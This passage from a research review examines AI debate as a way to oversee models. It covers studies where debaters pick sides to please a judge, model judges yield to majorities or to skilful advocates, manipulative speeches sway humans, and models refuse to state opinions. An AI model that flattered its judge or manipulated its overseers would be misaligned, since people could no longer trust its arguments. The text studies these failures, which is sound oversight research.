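Carro and colleagues call this sycophancy, meaning that the models tell the judge what the judge wants to hear. But a lawyer who could pick either side of a case might choose the one the judge was known to favor without changing her own mind about it. The experiment also had no condition in which the described judge agreed with the model or had no relevant opinions, so it is hard to say how much of the switching came from the judge's disagreement and how much from including any description of the judge at all.

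The result shows that a debater's choice of side can be a poor guide to what it believes. Kenton and colleagues had earlier let one debater choose its side to study whether models can persuade a judge of answers the models already believe, but they did not tell the models what the choice was for. A model that knows it has to win over a particular judge may choose its side based more on the judge than on its own beliefs.

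Letting debaters choose their sides could also cause a practical problem. If both know the judge's opinion, both may want to defend it, and the judge would then hear the opposing case only because the rules require one of them to make it.

### Speaking first and speaking last

In the alternating debates, the second speaker won more often. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, so if order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 and rarely more than 162. The second speaker did better than chance can explain in every pair except o3 and Gemini. Carro and colleagues attribute this advantage to the second speaker's extra opportunity to attack and to having the last word.

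The way the models got their sides could also explain the second speaker's advantage. The opener always chose its side, and often chose against its own stance to suit the described judge. That left the second speaker with the opposite answer, which was often the one both models normally gave. Models did better with that answer, as the next results show. Swapping which model opens doesn't help, because the new opener also chooses. To measure the effect of order alone, researchers would have to assign the sides at random.

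This result is why Carro and colleagues used only simultaneous debates in their 2026 study, which avoids the problem either way.

Human judges may favour the first speaker instead. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge alternating debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. When the model accusing the real culprit spoke first, 63 percent of judges got the answer right, compared with 41 percent when it spoke second. But the experiment used only four stories, and this model always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two, so the gap could come from differences between the stories.

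Early speakers also have an advantage when models discuss a question without a separate judge. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) found this when three models took turns discussing test questions with known answers and then voted. A capable model had less influence when it spoke after two weaker ones.

On value questions, the effect of speaking order depends on the model and can fade during a debate. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had models assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum. When two models answered at the same time and then read each other's reasons, GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in at most 3.1 percent of the conflicts. When they answered in turn, it readily agreed with verdicts it had already seen. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025),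 models played a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral participant in debates on abortion, climate change and gun violence. All three began further right if the Republican spoke first and further left if the Democrat did, but by the closing remarks their attitudes were about the same either way.

These discussions differ from a debate before a judge because the later speakers read the first speech before they commit to a view. Debaters with assigned sides can't change positions, so speaking order can sway only the judge.

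### Arguing for one's own stance

To test whether models argue better for what they believe, Carro and colleagues treated each model as two competitors, one arguing for the model's own stance and the other against it, and gave each competitor its own Elo rating. All four models had higher ratings when they argued for their own stance. In the alternating debates, Claude was almost level with o3 when both argued for their own stances, but it fell behind overall because it did much worse when arguing against its own. Models also won more consultancies when they argued for their own stance, whether they chose the side or the researchers assigned it.

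The researchers then had another model, GPT-5-chat, compare single arguments without being told which model wrote them or what stance that model held. Both arguments in a pair came from the same model and addressed the same question, one supporting the model's own stance and one opposing it. GPT-5-chat more often picked the opposing argument as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. The opposing arguments also attacked the opponent slightly more.

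Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest that the odd result about quality may resemble human lying, in which people work harder and tell longer, more elaborate stories, but they doubt how far the comparison holds.

The consultancy results are a problem for this conclusion because models still did better when arguing for their own stance, even though nobody refutes a consultant's claims. If refutation defeats lies, arguing for their own stance should help models more in debates than in consultancies. Carro and colleagues do not report that comparison.

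The ratings of the arguments make the conclusion even less plausible. If a model writes clearer and better-supported arguments against its own stance but still loses, argument quality probably doesn't decide the verdict. One question is whether a web developer should switch off all privacy settings on a social media platform to make money from the data. A model can write an excellent speech in favour and lose because the judge thinks doing so would be wrong. The researchers left room for this by asking the judge to weigh the arguments and then state "the right stance."

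### Shared opinions and easier sides

Two other explanations fit the results at least as well. The debaters and the judge may share opinions because developers trained them on similar text and similar human feedback. Or the answers that models favour may be easier to defend, which is surely true when the alternative is selling users' private data.

Carro and colleagues expected some sides to be easier to argue, so they had both models argue both sides in the simultaneous debates. This makes the comparison between o3 and Claude fair, but not the comparison between a model's own stance and the opposite one. If all four models oppose switching off the privacy settings, every debater arguing for its own stance is also arguing for the easier side, however often the models swap sides.

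The models seem to have agreed on many of the questions. After sorting the questions by the moral rules at stake, the researchers could describe the models' priorities with a single list. For example, the models put obeying the law ahead of keeping a promise every time the two conflicted. The judge usually picked the same answer to a question no matter which debater argued for it, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that its own opinions mattered.

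Questions on which the debaters disagree offer a way out. Let $s$ be the advantage of answer A for reasons unrelated to the debaters' beliefs, including the judge's opinion and the arguments available. Let $b$ be the bonus a debater gets for arguing its own stance. Both are measured in log odds, the logarithm of the odds of winning. Once two models have argued both sides, the difference in their skill cancels, and answer A's average advantage is as follows:

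| Own stances of the two debaters | Advantage of answer A |
|---|---|
| Both favour A | $s + b$ |
| One favours A and the other favours B | $s$ |
| Both favour B | $s - b$ |

The bonus cancels out in the middle row because two debaters who disagree either both argue for their own stance or both argue against it. Suppose A wins 75 percent of debates between two equally skilled models that both favour A, or odds of 3 to 1. If A also wins 75 percent when two equally skilled models disagree, one favouring A and the other B, then arguing for one's own stance gives no bonus. If A wins only 60 percent of those debates, or odds of 1.5 to 1, then arguing for one's own stance doubles the odds of winning.

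The published data from the simultaneous debates already include such comparisons for every question on which the four models disagreed. The analysis would therefore need no new debates, but there may be too few of these questions for a precise answer.

It would not show whether $s$ comes from the judge's opinion or from better arguments. To find out, researchers would have to ask the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, the 145 questions before it read any debate. If answer A still won when the judge had initially favoured B, the judge's opinion couldn't be the reason.

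Researchers could also try to assign beliefs at random. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) gave models invented identities that varied in age, gender, country, class, politics and personality, and had those that disagreed debate 131 personal conflicts. Politics and personality most affected whom a model blamed. But with three of the four models, every group of identities still tended to blame the person telling the story, so the role-play did not remove the models' shared leanings. A model that plays a conservative also may not believe what it says, and its arguments would then count as lies under the definition being tested.

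### Debates before human audiences

Human judges would help because their opinions don't come from the same training as the debaters'. People also disagree with one another, while a single model judge has only one set of opinions, so researchers could recruit judges who start on each side of a question.

A few very small studies have shown people AI debates on contested questions. Wang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters*, had two debating systems argue seven motions in spoken debates of about 20 minutes. The systems debated each motion twice, swapping sides, and three people voted before and after each debate. The side that gained more votes won. On four of the seven motions, the same side won both times, whichever system argued for it.

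Wang and colleagues think their audiences relied on personal beliefs when both systems argued reasonably well, which would match what Carro and colleagues saw in their model judge. But if the debates were decided by coin toss, the same side would still win twice on up to half of the motions. The same side winning twice on four out of seven motions is weak evidence that anything about the sides mattered.

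*Supporting Perspective Acquisition and Opinion Formation on Societal Issues* (Mibayashi, Urakawa and colleagues, 2026) also uses policy debates, but presents them as rap battles. GPT-5.4-mini wrote 40 battles on topics from Japanese school debating championships, such as whether to charge for ambulances. Six students watched 20 each, and their position changed in 63 of 120 cases. Complete reversals were rare. In 21 cases the student began undecided, and in 19 of those they ended up for or against the proposal. The study had no control group, and a student who had never thought about ambulance fees might have formed an opinion in two minutes without watching a battle.

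In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) compared AI debates with human ones on 60 motions about facts, values and policies. The AI debates appealed to at least as many values, such as security or equality, but spread them more thinly within each speech. People who didn't know which texts came from AI rated how clear and focused the values were, but did not judge who won, so the study doesn't show whether the difference affects verdicts.

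None of these studies compared models arguing for and against their own stance before human judges. Such an experiment would need two models that disagree on, say, assisted dying, each arguing both sides against the same opponent. If, on each side, the model that held that view moved judges further than the model that didn't, the difference couldn't be explained by the strength of the sides or the judges' own opinions.

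Human judges would still share some opinions with the models, because models learn from human writing. For example, most people also think the developer should leave the privacy settings on. The test would be most informative on questions where people disagree with each other and models do too.

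## Using language models as judges of contested questions

People spent a total of about 82 hours judging the debates in the COVID-19 study. Language models are much faster and cheaper, so researchers use them when they need many verdicts. For their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues collected 507 judgments from people and more than 75,000 from models. Training debaters on verdicts also requires more verdicts than people can easily supply.

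Developers may want a model judge to predict what people would decide or to decide well itself, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Posner (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o a case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia that earlier researchers had put to 31 American federal judges and to law students. The model decided more like the students, keeping closely to the legal rules. That makes it a poor predictor of federal judges, but someone who thinks judges should apply rules strictly might prefer its decisions. Researchers can check whether a model decides well when a question has an answer key, but on a contested question such as basic income they can check only whether it decides as people do.

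### The judge's own opinion

A model judge might vote for the answer it already preferred, whatever the debaters say. In the 2025 debates on moral and opinion questions, one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged every question many times, with different debaters. Carro and colleagues measured how often its verdicts on a question favoured the same answer:

| | Verdicts per question | Share for the more popular answer | Share if verdicts were coin tosses |
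|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Alternating debate | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Simultaneous debate | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The last column is a calculation, not a result from the study. Coin tosses rarely split evenly, so even a random judge would usually give one answer more than half of the verdicts. The actual judge was far more consistent than a random one would be, which fits Carro and colleagues' view that its own opinions affected its verdicts.

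The results would also fit if one answer had better arguments, but the consultancies offer some evidence against this. A consultant argued for each answer, unopposed, in four of the eight sessions. The less popular answer got 22.3 percent of all verdicts, so consultants who argued for it won at most 45 percent of the time. No opponent had given the judge a better argument, so the judge either had objections of its own or found the case weak. But a good judge would also think of objections, so this doesn't show that the judge was prejudiced.

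Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested 20 model judges on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland that had divided experienced human judges. Some of the 20 were the same model with more or less time to reason. Before showing the models any arguments, they asked for verdicts based only on the facts and the legal question. Each model judge chose its more common answer between 71 and 97 percent of the time, so most of the models had a fairly settled answer to these questions.

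### Judges with an assigned opinion

Researchers can test how much a judge's opinions matter by assigning them. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o personas based on their human participants' traits, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates in which the debaters knew the judge's persona, these judges were right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 70.1 percent for people and 69.8 percent for GPT-4o without a persona. When the persona was hidden from the debaters, accuracy fell only slightly, to 77.3 percent.

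The personas did not make the model a better predictor of people after debates. When the researchers gave models the same debates that people had judged, the model's verdict matched the person's 66.1 percent of the time with a persona and 67.9 percent without one. Some of this agreement comes from both being right. If a persona judge's mistakes had nothing to do with a person's, the two would still agree on

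$$0.785 \times 0.701 + 0.215 \times 0.299 \approx 61\%$$

of claims. The same calculation for the model without a persona gives 58 percent. Actual agreement was therefore about 5 points above this level with a persona and 10 points above it without one. The personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but if anything its mistakes became less like people's. After consultancies they did help with prediction, raising agreement from 52.2 to 64.7 percent.

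In their 2026 study, Carro and colleagues told model judges to hold either the correct or the mistaken general belief about a technology. They also tested the same models without an assigned belief. Accuracy before and after reading a debate was as follows:

| Judge | No assigned belief | Assigned belief |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% to 78.9% | 52.3% to 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% to 84.8% | 53.8% to 60.9% |
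| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% to 90.4% | 51.5% to 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% to 91.3% | 50.3% to 60.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% to 96.0% | 52.5% to 53.8% |

The right-hand column starts near 50 percent because half the judges had a mistaken belief. Only three of the ten changes are statistically significant: the gain for GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and the gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro with an assigned belief.

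Claude Sonnet 4's results differed from the averages. After debates, its accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent when its assigned belief was correct and fell from 13 to 8 percent when that belief was mistaken. Its answers matched the assigned belief 89 percent of the time before debates and 93 percent afterwards, whereas consultancies lowered the match from about 90 to 77 percent. As with human judges, one possible reason is that someone always defends the judge's side in a debate. GPT-5.2 also moved toward its assigned belief, while Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, and its accuracy rose from 4 to 20 percent when its belief was mistaken.

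Several differences between the two studies may explain why debate looks better in the earlier one. Rahman and colleagues used GPT-4o for their persona judges, and GPT-4o also improved in the later study. Carro and colleagues assigned mistaken beliefs that lead almost directly to the false claim, as with the supersonic airliners, whereas a persona in the earlier study who distrusts vaccines can still judge correctly whether cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical ones.

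The judges' instructions may also have conflicted. Carro and colleagues told them to answer authentically from the assigned perspective but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a judge that kept its belief may have done so to stay in character.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to give up a belief. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, the judges could not read the stories, so they had much to learn from the debaters. The models in Carro and colleagues' study could already answer most of the questions. A model judging a debate on basic income is in a similar position, since the main arguments were probably in its training data and it may already favour one side.

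The gap in ability between judge and debater may also matter. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to the debater, Claude Opus 4.5, to learn from it, while small models may be unable to follow the arguments. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model with no assigned belief, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent accuracy after debates.

### Panels of model judges

Several judges might catch one another's mistakes. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three or seven models, with assigned beliefs split two to one or four to three. The judges read a debate, gave their verdicts, and then discussed the claim for three rounds.

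In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a judge that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for judges in the majority. When the researchers required a consensus, the rate rose to 54 percent for dissenting judges and fell to 5 percent for those in the majority, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49 to 44 percent.

The judges were yielding to the majority rather than to better arguments. Judges in the minority dropped a correct answer 26 percent of the time and a wrong one 18 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in such panels. However, in an analysis that accounted for the judges' confidence, a gap of this kind could have been due to chance.

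Discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 percent in panels of seven judges drawn from five models, but accuracy fell slightly in panels of seven Claude Sonnet 4 copies. Judges in the minority on mixed panels abandoned a correct answer 11 percent of the time and a wrong one 28 percent of the time. The mixed panels also had varied demographic personas, so the improvement may not come from mixing models. Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model tested in unmixed panels, and debate had already pushed it toward its assigned belief.

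Panels of seven judges were no more accurate than panels of three. Copies of one model with the same assigned belief tend to make the same mistakes, so extra votes add little accuracy.

### How arguments move models on contentious issues

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) measured how human-written arguments change models' positions on 107 American controversies, from gun control to whether golf is a sport. The arguments came from ProCon, a website run by Encyclopedia Britannica. Five models answered questions on all the issues, and four more answered questions on ten issues where the first five disagreed. Each model answered each question in six neutral phrasings, 15 times per phrasing, both with and without arguments.

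Models often had firm positions when they were shown no arguments. For 39 percent of model-issue pairs, at least 95 percent of the answers favoured one side. On 21 issues, all five models gave nearly all their answers for the same side, so a mixed panel of them would have been close to unanimous before any debate began.

Arguments still changed the models' answers. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on removing historic statues, but it supported removal every time after reading only arguments for it and opposed removal 97 percent of the time after reading only arguments against it. A single opposing argument could also have a large effect. Llama 3.1 405B always criticized the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law, when it had read only criticism, but did so only 7 percent of the time when the text included one argument in the law's favour.

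Triedman and Shmatikov summarize these changes in an open-mindedness score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{100}{9}\sum_{c} w_c\,|p_c - p_0|\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{the majority answer flips}\}$$

Here $p_0$ is the share of answers in favour of a proposal when the model reads no arguments, and $p_c$ is the share after it reads a set of arguments $c$. The weight $w_c$ is 1 if all the arguments are on one side, 2 if they are split three to one, and 3 if they are split evenly. If support falls from 67 to 14 percent after three arguments against a proposal and one for it, the sum, which has a maximum of 9, grows by $2 \times 0.53 = 1.06$.

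On the full set of issues, the scores ranged from 5.2 for Llama 3.1 405B to 7.1 for Claude Opus 4. They are low because an issue adds to the score only if the majority answer flips. The largest weight goes to flips after equal numbers of arguments on each side. Such a flip might mean that one side's arguments were better or that the model had no stable view, so a high score is not clearly a good sign in a judge. Triedman and Shmatikov don't say whether models should be more or less open-minded.

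Simple arguments can also change a model's answers. Cisneros-Velarde (2026), in *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, gave five models lists of three to seven one-sentence arguments on 30 historical, political and religious questions. When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer yes or no, the share of questions on which it agreed with the arguments' side rose from 10 to 43 percent. But across all models and formats, most answers that had been negative or neutral stayed that way.

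Cisneros-Velarde then replaced the arguments with ones from other questions, and the effect shrank. He concludes that the models were responding to the content of the arguments and not just agreeing with the user. But an unrelated argument also doesn't indicate which side the user favors, so a model that simply adopts the user's side would show the same drop. Krügel and colleagues used a better comparison in their trolley experiments with people, giving some participants the recommendation without the reasons.

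### Predicting what persuades people

If arguments persuade models and people in the same way, a model could stand in for a human judge. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested this with posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion, invite challenges, and mark replies that changed their view. The researchers compiled 3,016 pairs of replies. Each pair answered the same post, and only one of the two replies had changed the poster's view. Eight models played the poster and judged each reply separately.

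The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Half of the replies had succeeded, so $p_e$ is 0.5. GPT-5.5 matched the writers most often, about 59 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.178. GPT-4o mini matched them least often, 54 percent of the time, for a kappa of 0.079. The models agreed with one another considerably more than with the writers, so adding more models would not fix the low agreement with the writers.

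The models did about equally poorly on claims about facts, values and policies. Long replies and replies with links tended to convince both people and models. People were more often persuaded by replies that introduced new material, whereas models favoured replies that stayed close to the original post. Purely emotional replies persuaded 42 percent of the writers and 24 percent of the models, but there were only about 60 of them.

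The wording of the task also changed the results. When the researchers asked the models to predict the writer's reaction as an outside observer, all eight accepted fewer replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had wrongly accepted a reply in 38 percent of its judgments and wrongly rejected one in 8 percent. As an observer, it wrongly accepted a reply in 9 percent and wrongly rejected one in 38 percent. A researcher could therefore make a model judge seem too lenient or too strict just by changing the instructions.

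Predicting whether a reply will convince a particular stranger is hard, because a reply that fails with one person may convince another, and a human reader might not guess much better. Models do better at matching the typical opinion of several people. *Debatable Intelligence* (2025) compared how models and people graded debate speeches. Some models, including Qwen-72B, agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with each other, though strong models tended to give lower scores.

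Picking the winner of a whole exchange seems harder than grading a speech. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (de Wynter and Yuan, 2025), five professional annotators and four models evaluated 51 informal debates, most between a person and a model. The annotators called 24 percent of the debates a draw, but the models almost never did. The models picked the second player 62 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for the annotators. Since that player was often a language model, the difference could reflect a preference for the last speaker or for AI-written text.

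The models also gave verdicts that conflicted with their own scores. Annotators chose the player with the higher total for argument strength as the winner in 73 percent of their judgments, but the models did so in only 55 percent. Asking a model judge to explain or score the arguments may therefore reveal little about how it reached its verdict.

### Skilful advocates and random verdicts

A judge should respond to arguments without simply rewarding the more skilful advocate. To measure this on their split appeals, Suttle and Lillis had four models write arguments for both sides of each case. They then paired arguments by different models at random and asked the judges to decide. Each advocate appeared equally often on either side, on average, so one that won much more than half of its cases was winning through skill. The researchers define a judge's persuadability for a pair of advocates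 as

$$p = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two advocates' wins and $n$ is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one advocate wins 75 percent of them, $p$ is 0.25.

For the pair with the largest gap in skill, usually GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o, $p$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.41 depending on the judge, which means the stronger advocate won 63 to 91 percent of the time. The advocates' skill influenced every judge, but this isn't entirely a fault, since a stronger advocate may also find better legal points. Weaker arguments improved slightly when the researchers gave the model writing them a summary of the real lawyers' arguments, which suggests that content mattered to some extent.

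GPT-5 nano, a small model, had the lowest average persuadability when it used minimal reasoning, but only because it could not tell which argument was better when it read both sides. It changed its verdict in 58 percent of cases when the researchers reversed the order of the two sides, while random verdicts would change in about half. When it read an argument for only one side, it was easy to persuade and abandoned its earlier verdict 82 percent of the time.

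Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in only 11 percent of cases when the order was reversed and in 7 to 11 percent after a one-sided argument, so it was probably relying on its own analysis.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less predictable. With a large reasoning budget, it changed its verdict after 11 percent of one-sided arguments, but after 55 percent when the prompt also showed its earlier verdict as part of a conversation. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy. Sycophancy should be a smaller problem in a debate than in a consultancy, because a debate has no single user to please.

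### Checks before trusting a model judge

Researchers can start by measuring the judge's own opinion, as they do for debaters. If its verdicts nearly always match that opinion, the debates are adding little, and the researchers should look for judges that start with the opposite opinion. Some models won't give a starting opinion. In tests by Triedman and Shmatikov, Claude Opus 4 refused 83 percent of the time on gun control, but stopped refusing once the prompt contained any arguments, even balanced ones.

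Researchers should have the judge read every debate in both speaking orders and discard verdicts that change with the order. They can then remove one side's speeches to test whether the remaining verdicts come from analysis of the arguments or from a fixed position. If the verdicts never change after the removal, the judge is ignoring the debate, but a judge whose verdicts nearly always change will probably follow whichever debater sounds more fluent.

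Model judges need to be tested separately for sensitivity to irrelevant features, such as length and formatting. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that model judges favour long answers more than people do and prefer their own writing. Invented references and elaborate formatting sway both model judges and people. Researchers can test for these effects by padding one debater's speech, adding a false citation to it or putting it into bullet points, then counting how many verdicts change. If the debaters are different models, the judge should not be a copy of either, because it may favour its own writing.

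Researchers can identify bad judges with little effort by testing them on questions with obvious answers, such as the low-ambiguity items in MoralChoice. But a judge that passes may still fail on hard dilemmas, because it can answer the obvious questions without weighing arguments.

If the model is meant to predict human verdicts, at least two people should also judge each debate in a sample. De Wynter and Yuan's annotators agreed closely about the quality of individual arguments, but their kappa for who had won was only 0.41. A model can't be expected to agree with people much more than they agree with each other. Researchers should also calculate the model's agreement separately for judges who started on each side, since a model could agree well on average by predicting the verdicts of basic income's supporters accurately and those of its opponents very poorly.

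## Scoring debates when there is no answer key

Suppose 200 people judge a debate on basic income, with side A arguing for the policy and side B against it. Before the debate, 100 judges favour each side. Afterwards, 10 of A's supporters switch to B and 30 of B's switch to A, so A wins by 120 votes to 80. Without an answer key, the experimenters have only the votes and any other measurements they took.

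The votes give these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Win rate for A | 60%, up from a starting share of 50% |
| Judges who reversed | 40 of 200 (20%) |
| Reversals toward A and toward B | 30 and 10 |
| Judges who kept their starting opinion | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Chance that two randomly chosen judges agree | 51.8%, up from 49.7% |

A's gain is probably not luck. If reversals were equally likely in both directions, a split as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen in only about two debates in a thousand. But the figures in the table don't show whether A won because it had the better case or because it had the better debater, who could have won just as many votes for B.

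### Opinion change and reversals

A large change in opinion shows that a debate affected its judges. In the example, the net change is 10 percentage points toward A, and manipulation can produce a change of about that size. In debates about detective stories, Liu and colleagues rewrote one side's speeches in a more manipulative style and left the evidence in the story unchanged. Human verdicts moved toward the rewritten side by 8.6 percentage points on average (interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers kept only rewrites that had changed at least one model judge's verdict, so a typical manipulation may have a smaller effect.

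Counting reversals in each direction gives more information than the net change. A would also win by 120 to 80 if 50 judges switched from A to B and 70 switched from B to A, but more than half of the judges would have changed their minds, which would suggest that their opinions were unstable to begin with.

A control group can measure this instability. Suppose another 200 people, again split evenly, answer the question twice without hearing a debate. Eight switch from A to B and 20 switch from B to A, evidently because the opponents of basic income were less sure of their view. A therefore gains 12 people, or 6 points, without a debate, so the debate accounts for only about 4 of A's 10 points.

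A high number of reversals doesn't mean a debate was good. In a 2026 study with an answer key, Carro and colleagues found more reversals after consultancy than after debate, but only debate made judges more accurate.

### Agreement among judges

Judges with different starting opinions may reach the same verdict because the arguments were good, or because a false claim in the transcript they all read fooled them. A unanimous verdict would get a perfect agreement score in either case.

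Agreement among model judges is even weaker evidence because models tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated how strongly errors were correlated within panels made up of copies of one model. On one test, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. If $n$ judges have errors with correlation $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

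$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. With a correlation of 0.7, seven judges are worth about 1.3. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best panel of three models was right 89.61 percent of the time, only 0.06 points more often than the best single model.

### Swapping the order and the debaters

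Researchers can measure stability by changing something that shouldn't matter, such as the speaking order, and counting how many verdicts stay the same. Unstable verdicts are a bad sign, but stability doesn't show that a verdict is right, since a judge who always votes for side A is perfectly stable.

De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, found that a model's stability can improve while its moral judgment gets worse. They trained a small Gemma model to argue about moral dilemmas from classic novels, rewarding the arguments that the model itself rated best. They then tested it on other material:

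| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas that changed with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Advice that accepted the user's framing of a situation | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Advice that sided with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Correct choices of a fable's moral | 56.5% | 53.4% |

Showing the untrained model four well-chosen examples reduced order effects even more, to 2.1 percent, but the model then accepted the user's framing in 29 percent of cases. Measuring only order effects would have made both methods look effective.

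Swapping the debaters is more informative, because it can separate a better case from a better debater. The experimenters run the basic income debate again with the debaters on opposite sides and 200 new judges, half starting on each side. If $c$ is A's advantage from its case and $d$ is the advantage of having the first debater, A's gains in the two debates are approximately

$$g_1 = c + d, \qquad g_2 = c - d$$

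The first debate gave $g_1 = 10$ points. The second could turn out in several ways:

| A's gain after the swap | Due to the case | Due to the debater |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10 | 0 |
| 4 points | 7 | 3 |
| 0 points | 5 | 5 |
| −10 points | 0 | 10 |

Two copies of one model share any weakness in arguing one side, so the experimenters need several different models, preferably with different political leanings. Even then, $c$ includes everything that makes A easier to defend before these judges, such as prejudices the judges share. A large $c$ rules out the debater's skill as the explanation but doesn't show that A is right.

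### Independence from starting opinion

In the example, 90 percent of the judges who started on side A voted for A, compared with 30 percent of those who started on side B. This 60-point gap measures how well a judge's starting opinion predicts the verdict. A gap of zero would be ideal if it meant that judges based their verdicts only on the arguments, but judges who tossed coins would also produce a gap of zero.

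He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, propose measuring whether starting opinions predict the change in opinion instead. A rational person can't expect to become more confident after hearing more evidence, because if she did, she should already be more confident now. Her starting belief shouldn't predict which way she will move. To test this, the researchers fit the line

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + M\, b_{\text{before}} + \varepsilon$$

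where the two $b$ terms are beliefs between 0 and 1, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the unexplained remainder. The slope $M$ is the Martingale Score. If it is positive, those who start out more favourable to a claim tend to move further in its favour, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment.

The researchers tested six models on questions from ChangeMyView and used another model to rate the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning. When models reasoned alone, the score was positive in all 18 combinations of model and instructions and averaged 0.10. At that average, two starting beliefs that differed by 50 percentage points would move about 5 points further apart with each step. When two copies of a model debated, the average was about 0.07, and only 4 of the 18 scores were distinguishable from zero. Debate may reduce entrenchment, but the estimates are too imprecise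 to be sure.

The researchers also checked the score against accuracy. On forecasting questions, models with scores further from zero made worse predictions. The researchers could not establish the same link for decisions about whether to accept academic papers, and they could not test it on ChangeMyView, which has no answer key.

The score is hard to apply to a single debate. Treating the 200 votes as beliefs of 0 or 1 would give $M = -0.1 - 0.3 = -0.4$, but only because judges at 1 can't go up and judges at 0 can't go down, so judges have to give probabilities instead of votes. Even then, fair judges who all hear the same evidence can have a nonzero score. In the death penalty example, the believer correctly moved from 80 to 92 percent and the doubter from 20 to 43, which gives a slope of about −0.18. Researchers should therefore calculate the score over many questions, so that the evidence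 sometimes favours each side.

A manipulative debater can also get a perfect score, because $M$ is zero if every judge moves 10 points toward A regardless of starting opinion.

### Confidence and rated argument quality

A rise in judges' confidence shows that they found the debate decisive, but not that they were right to. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, consultancy raised judges' confidence more than debate did, without making them more accurate. In the basic income example, supporters and opponents could both become more confident, although they can't all be right.

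Researchers can also ask people to rate the arguments, to see whether the judges had good material to work with. However, people rate arguments partly by whether they like the conclusion. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spend longer looking for flaws in arguments that contradict their beliefs and then judge them weaker. Deans-Browne and Singmann (2026), in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, measured people's beliefs about eight claims and found that these beliefs affected ratings more than the quality of the arguments did.

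Experts agree only moderately about argument quality. In a dataset that De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues used, agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.43 to 0.55, where 1 means identical rankings. A large Gemma model agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other. But on a larger set of arguments that ordinary people had rated, it picked the argument people preferred 95 percent of the time when the preference was strong and 57 percent when it was weak. Its ratings could be used to identify a debater who argues terribly, but would be of little use in a close debate.

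Good ratings also don't rule out manipulation. Liu and colleagues used only debates in which both sides met a model judge's quality standard, and the manipulative style still changed human verdicts. In the 2025 debates on moral and opinion questions, Carro and colleagues found that when models argued against their own stance, their arguments were rated higher but won less often.

### Knowledge gained and persistence

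Judges who know more about basic income after the debate are in a better position to decide. Researchers can measure what judges learn by asking factual questions before and after the debate and comparing the improvement with a control group's. A lopsided debate can still score well, because judges can learn facts that all favour one side. Suppose A's debater explains accurately that the payments would replace some existing benefits, and B's debater forgets to mention the taxes needed to pay for the rest. Judges' scores on the factual questions rise, but A wins because B's debater left out an important fact.

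The questions should therefore include facts that each side would want judges to know, and researchers should report the score for each side's facts separately. If judges learned only the facts that helped A, the debate was incomplete, and A may be ahead because its opponent was weak.

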